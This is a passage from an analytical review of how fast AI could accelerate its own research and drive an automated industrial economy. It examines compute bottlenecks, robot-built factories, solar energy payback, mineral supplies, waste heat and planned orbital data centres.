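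That record is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and may have made up for the missing experiments. Davidson considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely, which would mean a ceiling of at least 32. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by 5 orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware.

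### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even without a shortage of experiments, progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, must increase research effort by about 15%, or progress will slow down. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have each tripled every year. Tripling efficiency raises the score by about 7 points, so those 7 points must roughly triple research effort.

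The actual figure since the launch of coding agents seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 7 points would not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it came from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

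The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The latest points may be worth more than 9%, although a company can increase the computing it devotes to agents much faster than the agents increase its progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether the feedback would eventually sustain itself as AI took over more of the work. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work a chip can do. Both have to improve fast enough for the feedback to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the company's chips over more tasks without adding any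 labour.

For both capability and efficiency, Tadepalli compares the rate of improvement with the growth of research input, and a ratio above 1 means acceleration. The ratio for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07 in logarithms, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws, but he cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

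His model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so it cannot settle the argument about bottlenecks. The ratio of 1.07 also leaves it out, because it counts only staff as research input. If the input tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume after including experiments, the ratio would fall to about 0.84 and progress would slow down. On present evidence, the feedback on a fixed stock of chips is close to the threshold and probably below it.

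It could also exceed the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computation at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, particularly in work where a computer can easily check whether a change has helped.

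### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A fixed stock of chips can supply a great deal of research labour. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could supply 500 million tokens a second for the longest requests. That would be enough to run 10 million AI researchers that each need 50 tokens a second. Software that halved the computation per token would double the number of researchers the same chips could run.

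A company can also make each copy think faster by running fewer copies on the same chips, but each token then takes more chip time, because fetching the model from memory takes almost as long for a few copies as for hundreds. In Epoch AI's calculation for one rack with short requests, 870 copies would each finish a 1,000-token answer in about 1.3 seconds, while 87 copies would each take 0.9 seconds. Each copy would be 43% faster, but the rack would write only a seventh as many tokens, so each token would take seven times as much chip time. The real gain in speed would be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the delays between chips.

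Whether the company should trade many slow copies for fewer, faster ones depends on how well copies can share the work. Tadepalli assumes, as do Whitfill and Wu, that n times as many researchers produce at most n^λ times the progress, with λ no greater than 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5 and progress rose in proportion to thinking speed, a tenth of the copies would achieve 32% of the original progress at the old speed and 45% at the new one. The company would do better to keep its many slow copies unless λ were below about 0.16.

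Fast copies are more useful when all other work has to wait for one line of reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, a copy takes 2.3 days to work through a problem that needs 10 million tokens of sequential reasoning, and the other copies can't shorten the wait. At a speed 43% higher, it would take 1.6 days.

More copies may also run out of useful things to try. METR, a group that tests AI systems, let agents search for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed and kept finding improvements for longer. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

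A chip running an AI researcher can't be used for experiments. As each copy of the researcher needs less computing, the company can move chips from running researchers to running experiments, but only until experiments have nearly the whole stock. If experiments started with half the chips, this would at most double the computing available to them.

### Waiting for runs and trials

Given enough time, a fixed stock of chips can carry out any amount of computation, so under the sorting rule a shortage of experiments counts as a shortage of time. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats the months it takes to train a model from scratch as a separate bottleneck. The largest runs now take two months, so a company could train six generations a year, one after another. To improve efficiency by 5 orders of magnitude in a year, it would have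 to make each generation nearly seven times as efficient as the last.

Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could progressively shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took half as long as the one before, even an endless series would finish in four months. But halving the time on the same chips also halves the computation, so a factor of two from every improvement would go toward shortening the run instead of making the next model more capable. Delays within a run would also eventually prevent further halving.

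Software offers no such shortcut when researchers have to test a physical object. To gain the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude in chip efficiency, they would need to test new designs. Turning a wafer into a finished chip takes 16 weeks, so if each design depends on the results of the last, researchers can complete about three rounds of design and testing a year, even if AI systems could draw each new design in an afternoon.

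## An economy on Earth that robots build

If robots could do all physical work, an economy could put most of its output into more factories, mines, power stations and robots. Its growth would then depend on how fast this equipment could reproduce itself. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that speed in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes full automation and doesn't estimate when, or whether, it will come.

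### The fastest growth with present methods

Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the dollars' worth of electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest full set, for 2017, divides the economy into 398 sectors. Other government data show what buildings and equipment each sector owns and how fast they wear out. To replace human workers, Binder adds one sector that makes robots and another that sells computing. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000, and a server with eight AI chips can handle the mental work of more than 100 workers.

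Suppose at first that nobody consumes anything. Each sector's output then has to cover the goods that production uses up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the output of every sector, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the capital that wears out and K the capital needed. If a factory worth $1 million makes $1.2 million of goods a year, it might use up $500,000 of materials and lose $100,000 to wear. That leaves $600,000 to reinvest, so the factory can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year. With 400 sectors that need each other's goods, one mix of output can grow fastest, and its rate is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who described it. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or 14 months at a rate of 0.6.

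The table starts with free labour and adds one cost at a time. It assumes factories run day and night, except for normal maintenance.

| Cost added | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
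| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, get a similar result from much less data. American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one. They also calculate that a $100,000 humanoid robot working day and night could earn back its price in five months, but new factories would also need to be built, which raises the estimate to a year or two. They call their work a rough note, and in one place they give "a few years" instead of one.

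Present production methods suit an economy with scarce workers and cheap capital. Robots need no offices or driver's cabs. If the economy doubles every year, it also doesn't make sense to build a machine that lasts 30 years, because for most of its life the machine would be a negligible part of the economy. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would allow faster growth, as would some American production methods of 1947, which used more labour and less equipment. With such changes, but no new technology, Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months.

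### Getting there from today's factories

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for this. Machinery would have to grow from 1.1% of American output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) therefore calculates the fastest route from the present mix to the new one without letting anybody's consumption fall. It measures progress by energy production, because everything needs energy and it is the slowest essential sector to expand. On that route, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

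Once investment exceeds about 70% of output, investing more doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the makers of machines and metals can't expand any faster. Converting houses and shops into factories would save a few months at most, since people still need most of these buildings and the buildings contain little useful machinery.

Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. As a check, he cites a 2025 Epoch AI study, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand suddenly jumped. The two estimates are roughly consistent, but both imply rapid growth. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made. Going from there to 20 million in four years would mean doubling about every six months, while Epoch AI found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established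 kinds of robot.

Output might rise before there are many robots. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI systems advise them on each task and plan the work of whole firms. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better firms, and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. The threefold gain looks too high. They base this estimate on the gap between top and average firms, but Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of that gap, since the rest reflects prices, location and measurement errors.

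### Which sector holds growth back

To find the bottleneck, Binder calculates a payback time for each sector. This is how long the sector's capital takes to produce as much of its own product as went into building that capital, directly or through other industries. For a steelworks, the steel that went in includes the steel in the building, in the cranes that put it up and in the mines that supplied the ore. No economy can keep growing faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any sector it depends on. If power stations take 1.57 years to return the electricity that went into them, electricity generation can't keep growing faster than 0.64 a year, even if everything else is unlimited.

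The next table compares an economy that uses energy as America does now with one that runs entirely on electricity from ordinary solar farms. Both have robot workers and no offices. The comparison leaves out construction delays.

| Sector | Payback, present energy (years) | Ceiling on growth per year | Payback, solar electricity (years) | Ceiling on growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.111 | 9.0 | 0.011 | 88.6 |
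| Electricity | 0.082 | 12.3 | 1.566 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 12.6 | 0.079 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 20.1 | 0.053 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 35.8 | 0.028 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

Binder concludes that energy limits growth most. That is convincing for the solar economy, which grows at 0.48 a year under an electricity ceiling of 0.64, but much less so for the economy with present energy, where the lowest ceiling, for oil and gas, is about eight times the growth rate of the whole economy. A payback time counts only the sector's own product, and most of the slowdown comes from sectors that need one another's goods. When Binder makes energy free, growth rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the doubling time falls from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and similar goods then limit growth. In the solar economy, free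 energy would roughly triple the growth rate if all else stayed the same.

An economy that started on fossil fuels couldn't rely on them for long. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would wreck the climate. Ore that is harder to mine would limit growth far less. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. The same increase for oil and gas would cut it to 0.41.

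### A solar system that repays its energy in ten days

Ordinary solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as it took to make them, because most of their mass is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. Binder asked how light a solar power system could be if it had to last only one year and worked out a design with the help of Anthropic's Claude models.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel turns a quarter of this into electricity, and dust, heat and wiring reduce that output by a fifth, to 40 watts. Making a square metre of the panel alone takes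 4.08 million joules, which it generates in 28 hours.

The equipment that moves and stores the electricity takes more energy to build than the panels. Binder uses aluminium cables on steel towers, and iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and rust it as they discharge. With 1,000 kilometres of transmission, adding batteries shortens the payback time from 12.3 days to 10.4, because the lines no longer have to carry the noon peak. Nearly two-thirds of the energy then goes into the electrical equipment between the panels and the user.

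Better manufacturing could shorten the payback time further, but not by much. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore, rock or oil into each finished material. If every process used only that minimum, the payback time would be 3.4 days.

These figures leave out the factories. The cell that smelts the aluminium takes 2.6 trillion joules to build, and a year's aluminium from it embodies 62 trillion, so about 16 days pass before the energy in its output equals the energy in the cell. In a slowly growing economy one can ignore this, because the cell works for years. In an economy that doubles in two weeks the average machine is only about three weeks old, and its construction makes up much of the energy cost. For the 1,000-kilometre design with storage, Binder's sum over 36 manufacturing processes gives

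10.4g + 154g² = 1,

where g is growth per day and the second term is for the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, compared with 35 if factories cost nothing.

| Design | Energy payback | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
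| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Even if its factories were as heavy as today's, the last design would still double in 32 days, before counting delays. The technology is less certain, because nobody makes this kind of perovskite cell at scale, and one catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The delays are partly guesses, because Claude estimated how quickly robots could build each factory.

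### When waiting matters more than energy

An economy that grows quickly loses a lot by waiting, since energy tied up in a half-finished cable could have gone into something that was already producing more energy. If growth is g and the average wait is τ, each joule in effect costs e^(gτ) times as much. Leaving factories aside, the highest growth rate for a payback time T then satisfies

gT × e^(gτ) = 1.

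Binder argues that delays become the binding constraint as payback times shrink. By the equation, this happens when gτ exceeds 1, which is when the delay is more than e (about 2.7) times the payback time. Beyond that point, cutting the delay by a given percentage increases growth more than cutting the payback time by the same percentage. For a payback time of 10.4 days, the threshold is a delay of 28 days.

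If all the factories stand side by side, the average delay in this design is 2.4 days, much of it spent waiting for the first sunrise, so energy is still the more important limit. The materials pass through two or three transport links, and about ten days of shipping, loading and storage at each link would make time the more important limit. With no transmission or storage, and with manufacturing at its thermodynamic minimum, the payback time is 0.4 days and the delay is 1.4 days, so time already matters more.

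If delays stayed as long as they are today, time would limit growth far more than energy would. With an average delay of two years, energy production could still double about every five months, because each joule invested returns so many once the wait is over. Halving the delay would raise the growth rate by 67%, while halving the energy payback time would raise it by only 17%.

### Minerals for a petawatt

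Humanity now uses about 18 terawatts of power. Binder's panels would have to cover about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden, to supply this. Panels on all the land on Earth would yield 6,000 terawatts. He has calculated how much of each element such systems would contain. These amounts grow in proportion to power, so they also determine how much power the systems could supply before each element ran out.

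| Element | Million tonnes per petawatt | Reserves run out at | Known resources run out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 61 TW or less | no estimate |
| Iodine | 91 | 69 TW | beyond 6 PW |
| Tin | 12 | 0.48 PW | no estimate |
| Nickel | 259 | 0.54 PW | 1.4 PW |
| Copper | 884 | 1.1 PW | 1.7 PW |
| Lead | 61 | 1.6 PW | beyond 6 PW |
| Iron | 27,500 | 3.2 PW | beyond 6 PW |
| Zinc | 21 | beyond 6 PW | beyond 6 PW |

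Caesium and iodine would run out first, before energy use reached four times today's level. Neither shortage is likely to stop growth, because seawater contains plenty of iodine and it should be possible to make perovskite solar cells without caesium. Nickel could also come from the seabed, since one region of the Pacific floor holds about 270 million tonnes.

Binder's figures imply that the system would use up copper reserves before panels covered a fifth of the land, and all known copper resources before they covered a third. This contradicts his remark that copper would begin to limit growth only once panels covered most of the land. The remark would be right only if miners also found and extracted the 3.5 billion tonnes of copper that geologists think are still undiscovered, which would allow 5.7 petawatts.

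Copper gets harder to extract as the best ore runs out. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that below about 0.1%, most copper is not in grains that a mill can separate but in atoms scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock. Extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Copper accounts for about 0.4 of the 10.4 days of payback, so using copper from ordinary rock could add between five weeks and a year to that time.

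Using aluminium instead would be much cheaper. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much, and a kilogram of aluminium takes about twice as much energy to make, so the total energy needed hardly changes. A shortage of copper would therefore force engineers to change the design well before Binder expected, but it probably wouldn't stop the expansion.

The machines that use the power may need more copper than the machines that supply it. Binder's system contains 0.9 tonnes of copper per megawatt, while a data centre contains about 30. At that rate, data centres drawing 33 terawatts would use up the world's copper reserves. At Macquarie's low estimate of 4.2 tonnes per megawatt, it would take about 230 terawatts.

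Fast growth also makes mining harder. Today's energy use would have to double six times to reach 1.1 petawatts, which would take about three months at 16 days per doubling. The last doubling would need nearly 500 million tonnes of copper in 16 days, more than mines now produce in 20 years. A new copper mine now takes 17 to 23 years to open, so growth at this speed requires either robots that can open mines in days or a design that needs hardly any copper.

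### How much room sunlight and land leave

Even with unlimited minerals, energy use could double only about eight times from today's level before reaching the 6 petawatts that solar panels on all the land would supply. That would take a little over eight years at one doubling a year, or four and a half months at one every 16 days. Waste heat might end growth sooner.

Forethought estimates that chip production could grow 300,000-fold on Earth's sunlight. It gets this figure by multiplying a 3,000-fold increase in the energy the economy captures by a 100-fold increase in AI's share of electricity, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. If all energy use grew 3,000-fold, it would reach 54 petawatts, more than Binder's panels could supply even if they also covered the oceans. If electricity use alone grew that much from its average of about 3.5 terawatts, it would reach roughly 10 petawatts, which is closer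 to the 6 petawatts available on land.

The AI data centres in place at the end of 2025 would draw 30 gigawatts at full power, which is already almost 1% of the world's electricity, so AI's share has less room to grow. If AI took 10–30% of the 6 petawatts, it would still have 20,000 to 60,000 times as much power as those data centres, an increase of more than four orders of magnitude.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether limits like these could prevent AI from raising economic growth to 30% a year. It finds that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold. Buildings and roads cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built-up area could grow about 67-fold, which the paper rounds up to 100-fold. It concludes that shortages of land, energy or capital are unlikely to block such growth.

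Their energy figure compares all the sunlight that reaches Earth with human consumption. They put sunlight at 4.4e16 watts and consumption at 40 terawatts. Davidson and Hadshar use 2e17 watts for sunlight, and Binder's figure for consumption is about half as large. Correcting both would raise the ratio to about 11,000, but with Binder's panels on land, only a factor of about 330 is usable. The argument still works, because land allows growth by a factor of only 67.

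However, it shows only that physical limits are too far away to prevent the acceleration, and a fast-growing economy could still reach them soon. At 30% a year, an economy grows 67-fold in 16 years and 330-fold in 22, so an explosion that began in 2040 could run into these limits around 2060.

### How much faster robots could get

Growth may speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve each time production doubles a certain number of times, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that this number would be one to five for robots. Robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast.

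Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast robots could possibly multiply. They consider doubling times of days or weeks physically possible because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They then check whether robots could reach that speed before filling the planet. If each robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of Earth's sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. That is a billion times as many as manufacturers have made so far. On Davidson and Hadshar's middle assumption, the experience of building that many would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours.

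The factor of a billion applies only to humanoid robots, which hardly exist yet. Steelworks, mines and power stations are already large industries, so they have much less room to gain experience. If 5% of the sunlight were available to the whole economy, its energy use could grow about 560-fold. The same middle assumption would then cut the doubling time from a year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any equipment that improves more slowly than robots could hold back the rest.

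### Objections

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The reader who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, because the von Neumann rate is an upper limit, and four things in particular could keep an automated economy growing well below it.

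Binder himself points to the first. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains than cables and plastic film do, and he thinks they could be more of a constraint than energy. Input-output tables are poorly suited to testing this because they measure machinery in dollars, as if machines of the same price were interchangeable, so they can't show a shortage of one essential kind. For example, he calculates a payback time of only ten days for computing, but in 2026 buyers of high-bandwidth memory couldn't get more of it at almost any price.

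Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more factories at once can make up for long waits. This works if companies order early enough and have the specialised machines that chip factories use. The result also depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. The essay claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly matter, but in the series it cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. Plausible values for the computing power of a human brain span four orders of magnitude, so the cost based on the estimate Binder uses could be off by more than a factor of ten.

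Some work may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. This assumes that those workers could do the tasks machines can't. A 20-fold expansion is just over four doublings, so at these growth rates the remaining tasks could become a limit within a few years or even months.

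Governments could refuse to allow the expansion. Binder doubts that this would last, and so do Erdil and Besiroglu, because every country would have to hold back, and any that didn't would become far richer and better armed. But governments can slow growth without a worldwide agreement. Binder's shortest delays assume that permits take no time, and a system of solar panels that doubles every 16 days would need additional land the size of Sweden for its first doubling and twice that for its second. If each permit took a year, the wait would slow growth far more than the panels' payback time would.

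A lack of demand could also limit growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings. Growth could continue beyond that if people found new things to want, or if states and companies kept building because their rivals did. It could also stay fast while people consumed much of the output. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, and the goods people received would double at the same rate.

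## Getting rid of heat on Earth and in orbit

Binder's solar panels on all the land would supply 6 petawatts, and nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. A computer stores almost none of the electricity it uses and emits only a trace as light or radio signals. The rest warms the chips, then the air or water that cools them, and finally the planet. An economy that needs more energy may therefore also need more surface from which heat can escape, which is a limit of space.

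A 1-gigawatt data centre on a square kilometre of land gives off 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, about as much as the noon sun delivers. Wind and evaporating water carry this heat away from the site, but Earth as a whole can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

### How much heat the planet can take

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or 20 terawatts, slightly more than Binder's 18. Spread over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, this comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. By the usual estimates of climate sensitivity, each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by roughly 0.8°C. Today's waste heat therefore adds about 0.03°C, far less than the warming from greenhouse gases released by burning fuel.

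One degree of warming corresponds to 1.25 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 640 terawatts in total. That is about 30 times present energy use, or five doublings. An automated economy that doubled every year would reach that level in five years, and one that doubled every 16 days would do so in under three months. The oceans warm slowly, so much of the damage would appear only decades after the factories started running.

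This sum includes all the heat from fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion, because that energy was stored in the fuel until people released it. Solar panels on the ground add heat only where they are darker than the land beneath them, which was already absorbing sunlight.

Binder's sunny site gets 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. Suppose a solar panel there reflects 10% of the light and delivers 40 watts of electricity per square metre. On pale desert sand that reflects 35%, the panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand would, so it adds 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity. On ground that reflects 20%, it absorbs only 20 watts more, which adds 0.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A nuclear power station adds about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity, because it turns only a third of its heat into electricity.

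If all land reflected 20% of sunlight, generating Binder's 6 petawatts of solar electricity would add 3 petawatts of heat and warm Earth by nearly 5°C. Keeping the warming to 1°C would limit electricity to about 1.3 petawatts. Waste heat could stop a solar economy from growing after about six doublings, two doublings before it ran out of land. Panels that reflected the wavelengths they can't use would raise the limit.

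### Forecasts that heat will stop AI

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat to become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. They count fossil and nuclear power as new heat but not solar and wind, which is roughly right, although dark solar panels can add some heat. Their forecast can't be checked because they give no growth rate and no number for the planet's limit. The heat a body radiates rises steeply with its temperature, so Earth can shed more by getting warmer, and the limit depends on how much warming people can accept. They are therefore wrong to write that Earth's heat outlet is already working near its maximum capacity.

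They propose using AI to save more heat than it produces. For example, they estimate that finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They cite no source for either estimate, but if both are right, the fuel saved would contain about 10,000 times as much energy as the computers used. They also recommend keeping the world's total heat output at or below today's level. That limit is far stricter than waste heat alone requires, since today's output accounts for only 0.03°C of warming.

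Nachtrieb and Smith do give numbers. Their "Kelvin limit" is the point at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 100°C. They calculate the time to reach a limit as

t = k/r,

where r is the yearly growth rate of energy use and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use can still grow. For the Kelvin limit, k is about 10, which means a 22,000-fold increase. At 15% growth a year, the planet would boil in 67 years.

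*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) rightly objects that people would die long before that. For one degree of warming, k is only about 3.5, which growth of 15% a year would reach in 23 years.

The calculation also contains a small error. The result k = 10 follows only if Earth starts at about 255 kelvin, the temperature at which it appears to radiate from space, but the limit of 373 kelvin refers to the surface, which now averages about 288 kelvin. Using surface temperatures for both lowers k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years.

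The growth rate matters much more. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the 15% rate to all the energy the world uses, but it is the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres, which consumed only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1964. The Critical Post's *Planet-Wide Bottlenecks* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. The next table starts from these figures, except for its last row, which starts from the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025.

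| What grows | Years to one degree | Years to 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| All energy use, at 2% a year | 173 | 500 |
| All energy use, at 15% a year | 23 | 67 |
| Data centres at 15%, everything else at 2% | 63 | 107 |
| AI data centres, 1.8-fold a year | 17 | 28 |

The last row extends the current pace of AI construction, but data centres growing this fast would almost certainly run short of electricity or copper before heat limited their growth.

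In the simulation that accompanies the formula, energy use keeps growing until 2200, when the oceans run out of deuterium, the fuel for fusion. But according to the formula, they would have boiled a century earlier. Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". Smith works for Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which wants to put data centres in orbit.

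### The plans for orbit

For now, companies are looking to orbit mainly because power and building permission are scarce on the ground. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November 2026. A satellite needs neither a grid connection nor a local permit. It also gets sunlight almost all the time if its orbit follows the line between day and night. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at Binder's sunny site. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* puts the advantage at up to eight times.

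Google calls its research programme Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a radius of 1 kilometre. Each satellite carries solar panels and Google's TPU chips, and the satellites exchange data by laser.

On 1 October 2026, Google launched a first prototype, built with the satellite company Planet (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must stop to cool down. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links.

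In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the American communications regulator, the FCC, for permission to launch far more satellites, up to a million. A public notice by the FCC (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the system as a "first step" towards a civilisation that uses all the Sun's power. The FCC approved the plan, now named Starmind, on 25 November, for altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres.

Each satellite would supply its computers with 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. That is enough for about one rack of 72 Nvidia chips. All one million satellites would average 175 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 55 gigawatts that all the data centres on Earth used in 2025.

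None of these satellites is in orbit yet. Elon Musk wrote in August that the first would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and that launches would reach "significant scale in 2028", according to insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia*. The licence allows more time, requiring 100,000 satellites by November 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first 100,000 would together average 17.5 gigawatts, probably less than AI data centres on the ground added in 2026 alone.

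The start-up Starcloud is much smaller but further along with its tests. It put an H100 into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small model on it. According to Jewett's *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026), it has since raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites of its own.

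### Panels and radiators for one gigawatt

A panel in orbit that turns 25% of sunlight into electricity yields 340 watts per square metre, so generating one gigawatt takes about 2.9 square kilometres of panels.

The computers then have to get rid of that gigawatt. Space is cold, but a vacuum insulates like the wall of a thermos flask, and the heat can leave only as infrared radiation. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a flat radiator with two exposed faces emits

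P = 2εσAT⁴,

where A is the area of one face, T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect emitter. With an emissivity of 0.9, a radiator at 300 kelvin (27°C) emits about 830 watts per square metre. One gigawatt needs 1.2 square kilometres. Saxena cites an industry figure of 13,000 square feet per megawatt, which comes to the same area.

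A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the heat it emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At 350 kelvin (77°C), the area falls to 0.65 square kilometres. But the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow into it, and hotter chips waste more power and fail sooner. In low orbit, the radiator also absorbs infrared from Earth, which adds roughly 15% to the area needed at 300 kelvin.

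SpaceX has chosen a hot radiator. Its satellites have 110 square metres of two-sided radiator, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). By the formula, such a radiator must reach about 80°C to shed the average load of 175 kilowatts and about 113°C to shed the peak load of 250 kilowatts. The first temperature is plausible, but the second is hotter than most chips can safely run, so SpaceX probably intends peaks to be short, unless it uses heat pumps or the published area leaves something out.

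Such a system gets no harder to cool as it grows, provided that it stays flat and thin. Every square metre of panel needs about 0.4 square metres of radiator at 300 kelvin, whether the data centre draws a kilowatt or a gigawatt. A compact machine is much harder to cool because heat has to travel from the middle to the surface.

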